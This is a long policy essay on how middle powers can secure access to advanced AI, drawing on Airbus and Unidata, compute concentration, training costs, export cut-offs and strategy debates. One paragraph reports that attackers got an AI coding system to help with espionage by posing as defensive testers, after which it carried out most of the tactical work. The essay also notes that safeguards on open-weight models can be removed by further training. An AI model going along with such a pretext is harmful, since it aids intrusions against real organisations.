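For more than a year in the mid-1970s Airbus sold almost nothing. In 1977 it lent four planes to the American airline Eastern for six months, and Eastern then ordered 23. Airbus did not report a profit until around 1990, about twenty years after its founding. In 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The United States objected for decades to European governments' loans to Airbus. The World Trade Organization ruled that some of these loans broke its rules, as did some of the support for Boeing, and in 2019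 the United States imposed tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods. The two sides suspended the dispute in 2021.

Europe still did not make the whole plane. The original design relied on a new Rolls-Royce engine, but Rolls-Royce gave priority to an engine for the American company Lockheed, and the first Airbus flew with engines from General Electric. French and German companies made parts of those engines, and a French firm later became General Electric's equal partner in an engine for the best-selling A320. Airbus still needed American licences to deliver the 100 planes that Iran Air ordered in 2016, because they contained American parts. It had delivered three when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and revoked the licences.

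Because of Airbus, airlines in Europe and elsewhere can choose between two large manufacturers, which has almost certainly kept prices down. But creating this second supplier took two decades of public support, and it did not free Europe from American export law.

### Why Unidata collapsed

In 1973 three European computer makers, CII of France, Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, formed Unidata to compete with IBM. They planned a single family of compatible computers, with each company developing machines of particular sizes. France had created CII in the 1960s, after the United States refused to license the export of a large American computer for France's nuclear weapons programme.

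The alliance lasted about two years. One of CII's main shareholders disliked sharing the business with Siemens, its competitor in other markets, and some French officials feared that the German company would dominate. In May 1975 the French government chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, a French-based computer maker under American control. Siemens and Philips then wound up Unidata. Philips gave up large computers, and within a few years Siemens was selling large machines made by Fujitsu of Japan.

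Airbus and Unidata both had rival partners and nervous governments, but they divided the work differently. An Airbus partner that left would have had only parts, such as wings, whereas a Unidata partner that left kept a complete line of computers that it could offer to an American ally. Unidata also competed directly with IBM, the market leader, for customers whose software tied them to IBM, while the first Airbus was a kind of plane that Boeing did not make.

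### Pooled computing power

Europe has already pooled some of its computing power. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the European Union and more than thirty states, was set up in 2018 to buy supercomputers. It generally pays up to half the cost of a machine, and researchers across Europe get a matching share of the machine's time. The host country allocates the rest. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Every country that pays gets computing time even if the machine is in another country, which makes the arrangement easier to sustain than Unidata's.

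García-Herrero and Dutta count EuroHPC among the precedents for a wider coalition. They claim that shared computing power would make its members' dependence on the two superpowers reversible, but would not end it. A country with a fallback can keep essential services running after being cut off, and negotiate to regain access.

Rough arithmetic suggests that a useful fallback need not be enormous. If each of JUPITER's chips could produce 500 tokens (word fragments) a second with a good open-weight model, the whole machine would produce 12 million. Ten million doctors, officials and engineers using 50,000 tokens a day each would need about 6 million a second on average, and perhaps twice that at busy hours. The real figures could be several times higher or lower. Scientists would have to give up the machine, and someone would need to install the model, connect the hospitals and rehearse the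 switch in advance. EuroHPC built its machines for research and has no duty to do any of this.

Training competitive models needs far more. The European Commission opened a tender on 30 July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. In February 2025 it had spoken of €20 billion for gigafactories within its own investment plan. Brookings reports that the EU and its members will provide up to €10 billion and hope for at least €20 billion from private investors. If the total is €30 billion, seven sites would get an average of about €4.3 billion each. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, twenty times the programme's total.

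Dividing computing capacity among seven sites suits seven governments better than it suits a training run. A model that needs 100,000 chips for three months would need 21 months on a cluster a seventh of that size, and the leading developers would have moved on by then. Engineers can spread one run over distant sites, but slow links between them make that difficult. Brookings blames such fragmentation on states that compete over where the machines will be located and whose companies will lead. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) ranks the EU beside the United States and China because EU members lead in nearly every layer of AI except computing hardware. That ranking combines the strengths of separate governments and companies, which may never act together.

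Joint work on models is much smaller in scale. OpenEuroLLM, a project of about twenty European companies, universities and computing centres, began in February 2025 with €37 million to build open models for Europe's languages, roughly a tenth of what South Korea set aside for its competition. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, based on a declaration of intent, to work together on secure computing capacity, research and skills. Canada's electricity and its own developer, Cohere, complement Germany's industrial customers, but neither country has yet put anything into the alliance that it would find hard to withdraw.

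Brookings proposes binding, reciprocal public purchasing as a stronger tie between members. Their hospitals, railways and power grids would commit to buying from one another's companies, giving developers the kind of steady customer that Korea's engineers had in the telephone company. Leaving would also be expensive, as at Airbus, because the departing government's companies would lose access to the other members' contracts.

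Washington could still tempt members away from a pooled programme, as Honeywell's offer drew France out of Unidata. The United States runs a supply-chain partnership called Pax Silica, which Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. In August 2026 Reuters reported that a draft State Department letter told countries they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China. Its likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent alliance of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

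## How advanced AI differs from earlier technologies

AI differs from the technologies of the 1960s and 1970s in several ways, and each difference makes some of the old policy instruments more useful and others less. One difference is speed. Airbus took about twenty years to report a profit, which was possible because airliners change slowly. It was still building versions of its first plane in 2007. A government that backs an AI developer will not have twenty years to wait for a profit.

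### The cost of keeping up

In 1952 Austrian engineers began making steel commercially in furnaces that used pure oxygen, but American steelmakers made more steel in older furnaces than in these until about 1970. A country could therefore buy a steelworks and run it for a generation. Cars changed faster, although Proton, protected by high import duties, sold versions of its 1985 Saga until 2008. Memory chips changed faster still. A new generation came out about every three years, and by chipmakers' rule of thumb, the cost of a new factory doubled every four years.

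The cost of training AI models has grown much faster than that. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth since 2020 at 3.5-fold a year in its November 2026 figures. Each year, developers use about five times as much computing power for training, while a dollar spent on chips buys only about 1.5 times as much.

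Suppose a government gives its national laboratory a training budget equal to the leader's and then keeps it fixed. If the leader's cost multiplies by g every year, the laboratory's share of it after t years is

share = 1 ÷ g^t

| What grows | Growth a year | Share after three years | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a chip factory | 1.19 | 1/1.7 | 1/2.4 |
| Cost of frontier training, low estimate | 2 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
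| Cost of frontier training, middle | 2.5 | 1/16 | about 1/98 |
| Cost of frontier training, high estimate | 3.5 | 1/43 | about 1/525 |

A chipmaker in the first row could make up the difference by borrowing or using profits from its other businesses, as Samsung did, but a laboratory in the last row would need 525 times its budget.

Anthropic's accounts show similar growth. The company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A government that had matched the 2023 sum every year would now be spending at about a ninetieth of Anthropic's rate. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of training.

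Pooling budgets helps countries less with advanced AI than it did with aircraft. Ten countries with equal budgets can together spend ten times what each could alone, but this is a one-time gain. If the leader's training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, they rise tenfold in 22 months. If they double each year, that takes a little over three years.

Growth in training compute could slow, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI expects that they may capture a much larger share of that supply within a few years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of all AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate and chips kept improving at their past pace, training costs would rise about 1.7-fold a year. After five years, the fixed budget would still be only a thirteenth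 of the leader's.

Protecting an infant industry makes little sense at the frontier of AI, because a government would have to commit to a rate of growth in spending rather than a fixed sum. Policy tools it can revise every year, such as procurement terms and short contracts, become more useful.

### A service that can stop within hours

A firm that licensed a fibre process kept what it had learned if it later fell out with the supplier, but a customer who rents an AI model keeps only the answers it has already received. Renting also doesn't fit Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which a host government gains bargaining power once a foreign company has invested in something it can't move, such as oil wells. A government that rents a model has nothing to seize, and its engineers learn little from using it. After five years its bargaining position is probably worse than on the first day, because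 its offices have come to rely on the service.

Under the American order of June 2026, even customers who had bought Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access. The legal duty fell on the developer and not on the platforms, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, so using a second platform would not have helped. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mayer Brown warns that the same legal reasoning could extend to any company that sells AI-driven cloud products, particularly security tools.

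Licensing codes lose most of their purpose when customers rent access to advanced AI, because a customer is already free to export what it makes and holds no technology it could improve. Rules on notice and continuity of service matter more, but they protect customers only from the supplier's own decisions, since a company cannot promise to disobey its government.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with strong encryption, which the United States classified as a munition in the 1990s. Researchers and programmers published the methods anyway, and Washington dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. The parallel is imperfect because encryption software could run on an ordinary computer, whereas the largest open-weight models need specialised servers. A government that controls the chips for those servers can therefore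 still limit how useful a copy is.

CEPA argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of open models. That is true of copies people already have, but a restriction would make new copies much harder to get. In July 2026, there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and a trade group wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies to argue for continued access. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement that concentrating ability in a few closed models creates single points of failure. An American restriction could reach far beyond the United States because Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, is based in New York.

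### Who holds the computing power

Estimates of the concentration of AI computing power differ because they count different things. Most convert chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many simple operations per second. This is a fair measure of size, but not of how well a chip suits a particular job. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI research institute, estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

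| What the estimate counts | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips ended up, from customs and production records | United States 72%, China about 10% | Chips since 2022 |
| Where known AI computing clusters stand | United States about 75%, China 15% | May 2025 |
| What five American companies own, anywhere in the world | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | End of 2025 |
| What developers use to build and run frontier systems | United States and China together about 90% | 2026 |

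Epoch AI made all three estimates, and the customs estimate comes from its *Geopolitics of AI*. The five companies in the ownership estimate are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The owner of the chips decides whose work they do, wherever they are, but only the third row counts chips by owner. An American company's data centre in Norway adds to Norway's share in the first two rows and to the American share in the third.

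Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent the chips they train and run their models on, as a ministry does. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that owners rent out many large systems remotely, so the users may be in another country. A middle power can therefore use far more computing capacity than it hosts. In a shortage, however, it would compete for that capacity with customers who spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

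China's figures are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The gap in computing capacity between countries is wider for their largest single sites than for their national totals. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of that, and JUPITER, the largest machine Europe has pooled money to buy, has under 2 per cent.

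In Vaitsos's model, a second supplier lowered prices most, and concentration weakens that option. Buyers of petrochemical processes could turn to independent engineering firms, but no comparable group of firms sells large quantities of computing power independently of American technology. Concentration also makes chokepoints more useful in bargaining. Taiwan's TSMC holds one because it makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

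### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike steelworks, AI systems already do part of the work of improving their own technology. If they come to do most of it, a country that starts late might never catch up, however much it spends.

OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also admitted it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help.

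Researchers disagree about how much time these systems save. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, cites two estimates, about fourfold from Anthropic and about twofold from METR's own work. Both came with strong warnings, and both rely on self-reports, which deserve caution. An earlier METR trial found that the models of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, though METR now has evidence that newer models speed them up substantially.

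Speeding up one task also speeds up the whole project by a smaller factor. Suppose coding takes 60 per cent of a research team's time and AI makes it four times as fast, while planning, waiting for experiments and judging results take as long as before. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.55 of the original time, so the team works about 1.8 times as fast.

Results from small experiments may not apply to the most advanced models. AI systems have contributed improvements in public contests to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR warns that some of those ideas may already have been in the systems' training data, that failed ideas leave no record, and that a model with 124 million parameters behaves differently from one with hundreds of billions.

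The argument that late starters could be permanently shut out depends on a feedback loop in which AI does the research, so better AI methods also mean more researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from the available evidence that this loop could overcome the tendency of research to get harder as the easy ideas run out. A simplified version uses one number, r, which is how many times AI methods double in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 35 per cent longer when r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes eight months, the fifth takes five months in the first case and 26 in the second.

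Nobody knows r well, and the simplified version assumes that researchers never have to wait for chips. In practice they test ideas by training models, and a thousand automated researchers with the same chips as before would spend most of their time waiting for them. The evidence of faster progress so far does not settle the question. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributes them to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and not to AI doing research.

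A much weaker effect would still hurt followers. Developers use their newest systems in-house before they sell them, so a national laboratory works with older tools. A follower with a quarter of the leader's effective computing power stays seven months behind if both grow tenfold a year. If better tools let the leader keep growing tenfold while the follower grows only sevenfold, the lag reaches about sixteen months after five years.

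The best open-weight models have trailed by about four months on average in 2026, which suggests that no such divergence has happened yet. But if governments waited until they could see one, policies that depend on catching up, such as training engineers on older models, would already be losing their value. The possibility of divergence strengthens the case for bargaining early over access to the leaders' best tools, while the leaders still need foreign machines, memory chips and electricity.

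### Wider access and wider misuse

A licence to make synthetic fibre posed no danger in the wrong hands. Nuclear technology is the nearest precedent for AI, but a supplier could sell a reactor and refuse to sell an enrichment plant. The useful and dangerous abilities of a general-purpose AI model are harder to separate, because the ability to repair a program's flaws is nearly the same as the ability to exploit them. Developers instead add safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that probably no provider can make such safeguards perfect at present. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by training it further.

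In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding system for espionage against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attackers got the system to cooperate by telling it that it was doing defensive testing, and it then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, partly because the system produced false results that people had to check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that one full attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost only about £65.

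Suppliers therefore have a sound reason to limit some access, but they may also benefit commercially from doing so. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing in Washington that Chinese open-weight models posed risks, while other companies were defending open-weight models. Gordon (2026) reports that a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5. A developer that charges fourteen times as much would benefit from a rule that removed its cheaper competitor, whether or not the competitor's model was dangerous. This commercial interest does not disprove the danger, since the safeguards on open-weight models can be removed.

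Governments have mixed motives too. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that if safety measures can serve as political leverage, people should also examine how restrictions affect the concentration of power. A sound restriction usually covers a dangerous ability wherever it appears, while a merely convenient one targets a nationality or a single company. The June order applied equally to a Canadian hospital and a Chinese intelligence service. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. The limited release of Mythos Preview in April was easier to justify, because Anthropic chose partners who could repair widely used software.

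Even that release excluded people who had good reason to be included. Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, but no European institution could see them. Finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access, and after weeks of argument Anthropic admitted the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to the programme, as The Next Web reported.

The danger of advanced AI weakens any instrument that calls for universal access, such as the UN code, because a supplier can now refuse for reasons that most buyers cannot check. This danger also strengthens the case for giving buyers a way to check those reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national testing, including staff, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, a small fraction of the cost of one frontier training run. A government with its own testers can learn that a refusal is justified, or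 tell the supplier that the ability it is withholding is already freely available.

### Falling prices and the value of second place

A fixed budget loses ground to the leader every year, but it also buys a better model every year. Better methods alone make a model of given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and cheaper chips help further. These two trends together determine how far behind the fixed budget falls in time:

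lag = t × ln(g) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(c))

Here g is again the yearly growth in the leader's cost, c is how many times cheaper a given ability becomes each year, and t is the number of years. If c is 3, the laboratory whose spending has fallen to 1/525 of the leader's after five years is only about 2.7 years behind in ability. The leader's model from 2.7 years earlier cost about nineteen times the laboratory's budget, but the same ability now costs about one-nineteenth as much, so the laboratory can afford it. If the leader's cost only doubles each year, the lag is 1.9 years.

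The formula assumes that the laboratory learns new methods as they appear, which takes good engineers. Prices may also fall more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski write that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. That is roughly a tenfold fall in three years. At that rate, the lag in the 3.5-fold case would be 3.1 years.

Whether a lag in AI matters depends on whether the AI is used against an opponent. A model that explains fractions well to a ten-year-old this year will explain them just as well next year, and the child loses nothing if a school abroad has a newer one. The same is true of translating a clinic's leaflets or sorting tax forms. Brazil's computer buyers, whose machines lagged by more than five years, were worse off because they paid more for less capable computers, a problem that a school running a free open-weight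 model does not have. For such uses, falling prices strengthen the case for adapting existing models and weaken the case for building new ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) goes further and treats adapting AI to government and the economy as the race still open to middle powers.

That advice fits exporters less well. A German software company competes with American companies that use the newest models, so its position depends partly on the difference between their tools and its own, even if its own improve every year. In cyber defence the difference is nearly everything. Suppose each new generation of models can find flaws that earlier ones missed. The time for which attackers can use such a flaw is then

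exposure = defender's lag + time to repair − attacker's lag

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. The table uses a seven-month lag and assumes that defenders need two months to fix the vulnerabilities they find.

| Defender's model | Attacker uses the best open-weight model | Attacker gets round the safeguards of the newest closed model |
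|---|---|---|
| Newest closed model | Repaired 5 months early | Exposed for 2 months |
| Best open-weight model | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 9 months |
| A year behind the frontier | Exposed for 7 months | Exposed for 14 months |

A model a year behind the frontier is good enough for a school, but it leaves a power company exposed for more than half a year, even to attackers using free software. This estimate is rough, because models find flaws gradually and most intrusions still use old, unrepaired flaws. A hospital that has not installed last year's updates would gain more from installing them than from any new model.

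Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that much routine defence, such as sorting alerts and deciding which repairs are urgent, does not require a frontier model. Finding new flaws first does require one, but a country can use the findings without having the model. A developer that sent the flaws it found in European banking software to the banks would almost eliminate the defender's lag without giving anyone a tool for attack. Suppliers can share the findings much more safely than the model, so middle powers have a better chance of getting the findings.

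## How control may be distributed and what middle powers can do

A power company's safety may come to depend on who controls the best AI models and whether they tell the company about the flaws those models find in its systems. Control over advanced AI could be distributed in several ways, and some would leave middle powers much more freedom to act than others.

### Who could end up in control

One state could pull far ahead. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the leader's advantage "can only grow". This follows only if the feedback loop between better AI and faster research is strong and rivals cannot copy or steal the leader's methods, and nobody yet knows whether either condition will hold. Even a state that pulled far ahead would need things from abroad. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*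 says the gap between middle and great powers may widen, but expects the great powers to keep depending on outside resources and other countries.

Control over advanced AI could be split between two blocs, one led by the United States and the other by China. Brookings counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, and 29 founding members of the rival organisation that China launched in July 2026. Kazakhstan joined both. A country that both sides want can bargain with each, but the two leaders can also make decisions without consulting anyone else. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman called November's summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents both "inconsequential and chilling".

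Under tiered access, the leading state would at first keep the newest systems for itself, then admit allies in order of trust. Australia already waited two months for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. If AI spread widely instead, open-weight models would stay close enough to the frontier that no government could ration access. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, calls this pattern of catching up within months a "rubber-band dynamic" and the great equaliser, "for now".

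These arrangements can coexist. Anyone can already download a good translation model, while access to the best tools for finding software flaws is closer to tiered. States may also matter less than these arrangements imply. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private firms are writing the rules of the AI era. That is largely right for prices, safeguards and launch dates, but too strong for cut-offs, since one letter from Washington overrode Anthropic's plans in an evening.

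### Four scenarios from two variables

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026), bases the choice of strategy on two variables: how fast the frontier moves and the frontier premium, meaning how far cheap alternatives fall short of the frontier. The two variables together give four possible worlds.

In *Chokepoint World*, progress is fast and the premium is large. Extra computing power keeps bringing big gains, developers learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and export controls keep China short of chips. The American lead grows quickly, and the US government has the ability and the incentive to restrict the best systems. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage would guard its models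 closely, even from third countries. The United States gains most, along with any country that makes something American developers cannot replace.

The other names, *Transform or Die*, *Tiered Access* and *Adopt for Advantage*, most naturally fit the three remaining combinations. If progress is fast and the premium small, strong models reach everyone soon after the leader has them, and the gains go to the firms and governments that reorganise their work quickest. A ministry that takes 18 months to start using a model would gain little from earlier access to frontier models.

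If progress is slow but the premium is large, suppliers have time to sort customers into lasting ranks. Allies near the top and their companies gain. But slow progress also gives excluded countries time to build a substitute, as Europe did with its Ariane rocket. If progress is slow and the premium is small, AI is much like the steel furnaces of the 1960s. A country can copy it or buy it cheaply and learn from it for years, so the gains spread widely among countries with competent firms.

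The Carnegie paper acknowledges that the two variables are linked, because an approach that depends on huge amounts of computing power can produce both rapid progress and a lasting lead. Suppose fast progress and a large premium each have a 50 per cent chance. Chokepoint World, which requires both, would have a 25 per cent chance if they were independent and a 35 per cent chance if fast progress made a large premium 70 per cent likely.

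Winter-Levy and his colleagues conclude that leverage at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the worst ones. When the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and gather information. The table extends the comparison to other moves, and its ratings are rough judgements.

| Move | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |
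|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a chokepoint | Very useful | Useful, mainly as income | Useful for a higher rank | Useful, mainly as income |
| Agree formal access with the leader | Useful if the leader honours it | Little use | Very useful | Little use |
| Keep downloaded models and some chips | A partial fallback | Very useful | A partial fallback | Very useful |
| Train staff to test and adapt models | Useful | Very useful | Useful | Very useful |
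| Build a national general-purpose model | Falls behind quickly | Free models match it | Could work, at a high price | Free models match it |

The chokepoint advice is sound for countries that already hold a chokepoint, but harder for others to follow. The Carnegie paper's examples, Taiwan's chips and China's electric vehicles, are both bets that succeeded. Taiwan's state laboratory also backed a biotechnology drive that had produced little after thirty years. Staff who can test and adapt models are a less dramatic investment, but they are useful in all four worlds, and a country can employ them without agreement from abroad.

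### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House starts from the country's circumstances instead of the technology's path, and offers four routes.

A country that specialises invests in one or two parts of the supply chain and makes itself indispensable there. It should audit its existing strengths, block foreign purchases of strategic companies, and trade what it makes for guaranteed long-term access to models. A country that aligns commits itself to one superpower in return for preferential treatment, as the United Arab Emirates has done. Chatham House recommends that the terms be put in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them, and that the junior partner keep enough engineers to judge what it is getting and to leave if necessary.

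Under a sharing strategy, countries pool their money and negotiate together, which works best when they face a common threat and can discipline one another. Chatham House thinks small groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may manage this more easily than the whole European Union. A country that hedges, following the model of Japan, buys from several suppliers and keeps real independence only for defence and essential services. Hedging requires highly skilled buyers, and it may make the United States, China and Europe suspicious.

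| Route | What it assumes | Evidence from earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Customers will go on needing the part | TSMC supports this; the Dutch dispute over Nexperia warns that a rival may hold a later step |
| Align | The superpower will keep its side | Congress changed the law fifteen years into a thirty-year promise of fuel for India's Tarapur reactors |
| Share | Members gain more by staying than by leaving | True of Airbus; false of Unidata, and of the Andean Pact once Chile wanted investment more than control |
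| Hedge | Engineers can combine foreign parts, and suppliers will tolerate it | Hyundai's Pony supports the first half; the Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese technology |

A country can follow several of Chatham House's routes at once. The Netherlands specialises through ASML and shares through the EU, and Dutch offices that use American clouds are in practice aligned with the United States. Earlier cases do not show whether a written guarantee of access to a model would survive a national-security order, because no government has yet tested such a guarantee.

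### Leicht's case for integration and Caffarra's reply

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, argues that middle powers need the best AI but cannot build it, so they must import it on better terms. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht gives three reasons why second-best AI may not be enough. Firms compete with foreign firms that have better tools. Attackers will have nearly the best models. And a government could be swamped by AI-written lawsuits, regulatory filings and public messages without comparable tools to process them.

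Leicht thinks the present ways of importing AI (open-weight models, ordinary paid access and consumer subscriptions) are all unreliable. He wants governments to sign framework agreements with developers that would cover government use and set conditions for private contracts. He is harsh about national champions because they fail slowly. A minister who has put several hundred million into one has a reason to wait another year rather than admit the money is lost.

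In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that mutual dependence would give an American supplier a reason to keep such an agreement. Allies would supply chipmaking equipment, components and factories that America needs, and America would supply AI. He argues that this kind of alliance should be steadier than one built on shared values, which changes with each election. America also has a reason to make a deal soon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, urges Washington to become the default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative.

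Leicht acknowledges weak points. Washington is trying to bring home the industries it wants allies to contribute, so an ally's advantage may be temporary. If ASML shared enough know-how for America to make its machines, the Netherlands would lose its advantage. Washington had also halted a technology deal with Britain, apparently to win concessions on unrelated trade matters. By June 2026 Leicht was telling Reed, in an interview, that allied democracies should build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. This is hard to reconcile with his warnings about national champions, although those were aimed at small national efforts. The project would cost $125 billion a year, about 18 per cent of what five American companies may spend in 2026, and that share would shrink if their spending kept growing.

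In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra criticises a later version of the argument, Leicht's essay *The Alliance Engine*, in which America supplies the models and Europe the factories and industrial data. She objects that income goes to whichever side would earn more if the deal ended. A model built into a factory has to take in its processes, prices, contracts and correspondence, after which the factory cannot easily leave. She thinks no contract survives long once circumstances change.

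A standard bargaining formula makes the disagreement precise. If the two sides jointly earn V, the factory would earn a without the deal and the developer would earn b, and they split the extra profit equally, the factory gets

a + ½ × (V − a − b)

Suppose V is $100 million a year.

| | a | b | Factory gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When they sign | $40m | $30m | $55m | $45m |
| Five years later, with the factory locked in and the developer able to sell what it learned to a rival | $10m | $50m | $30m | $70m |
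| Five years later, with a replaceable model and no data leaving the site | $35m | $30m | $52.5m | $47.5m |

In the middle row, the factory earns less than if it had never signed. Leicht's argument works only if the last row is achievable, and Caffarra thinks it is not. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) reports Leicht's reply that deep integration stops either side from expropriating the other. She answers that Europe heard similar promises about search engines and app stores, which were supposed to need European businesses as much as those businesses needed them.

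Earlier cases mostly support Caffarra's premise about outside options. Occidental gave in to Libya because it had no other source of oil. Mexico had the most power over foreign carmakers before they arrived. Proton, which got its first car from one company, learned much less than Hyundai, which combined technology from several. China's car industry is a less obvious parallel. Chinese parent companies learned from their foreign partners, and in Caffarra's story the European factory is in the foreign carmaker's position. But the ownership link explained little of the improvement in the parent companies' cars, so some industrial know-how will probably leak whether or not Europe signs.

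Her claim that long contracts almost never hold is too sweeping. Westinghouse's old licence still bound Korean reactor builders decades later, though this is little comfort to buyers because the contract favoured the supplier. Her remedy, that Europe should build its own stack, also has a mixed history. Airbus succeeded as a pooled project that bought American engines, while Brazil's attempt to make whole computers left buyers with worse ones. Cases from the 1970s can't show whether a model installed in a German factory can be kept from passing on what it learns. That is a technical question, and a manufacturer could test part of it now by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

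### Australia and the reliable ally

Australia has few chokepoints and a close alliance with the United States, so the dispute there is about how far to trust an ally. One side favours "managed dependence", a term from the United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence*. The Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why* argues that training a frontier model will probably cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and that countries such as France, Japan and India have spent heavily without matching the leaders. It recommends that Australia instead press for priority access for trusted allies, or for a tiered system in which security agencies and vetted defenders get the strongest models. It also recommends that Australia offer its new AI Safety Institute's help in testing models, so that officials restrict a model only on evidence that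 others can check.

The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), published three days after the June order, replies that "managed dependency is not enough". Negotiators can improve terms gradually, but an order from Washington ends access all at once. The article doubts that Australia could use its minerals as leverage, and it recommends that the government identify the capabilities it cannot do without and build those at home. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* goes further, calling for an Australian-owned model and for foreign companies to reserve part of their local data centres for Australian use.

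The Strategist is right that alliance alone gives weak protection. The United States restricted the French and German Symphonie satellites, and the June order applied to allies too. The Strategist is also right about minerals, but its point applies less to countries that mainly mine ore, because their customers have time to find other suppliers. China's controls on rare earths worked because it refines most of the world's supply.

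But managed dependence still makes sense for the one use where owning a model would help least, which is finding new software flaws before attackers do. A domestic model a year behind the leading ones would be of little use to defenders. Australia would do better to secure early access to foreign models and a fallback for when that access ends. Leading on ethics would not secure early access because, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* observes, the American licence schedule does not include charters signed in Canberra.

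### Enough capacity to choose

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty" for Europe, Japan and South Korea. They would keep enough capacity of their own to change suppliers, rather than seek self-sufficiency or rely only on good terms of access. They would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and data centres, and leave applications to each country.

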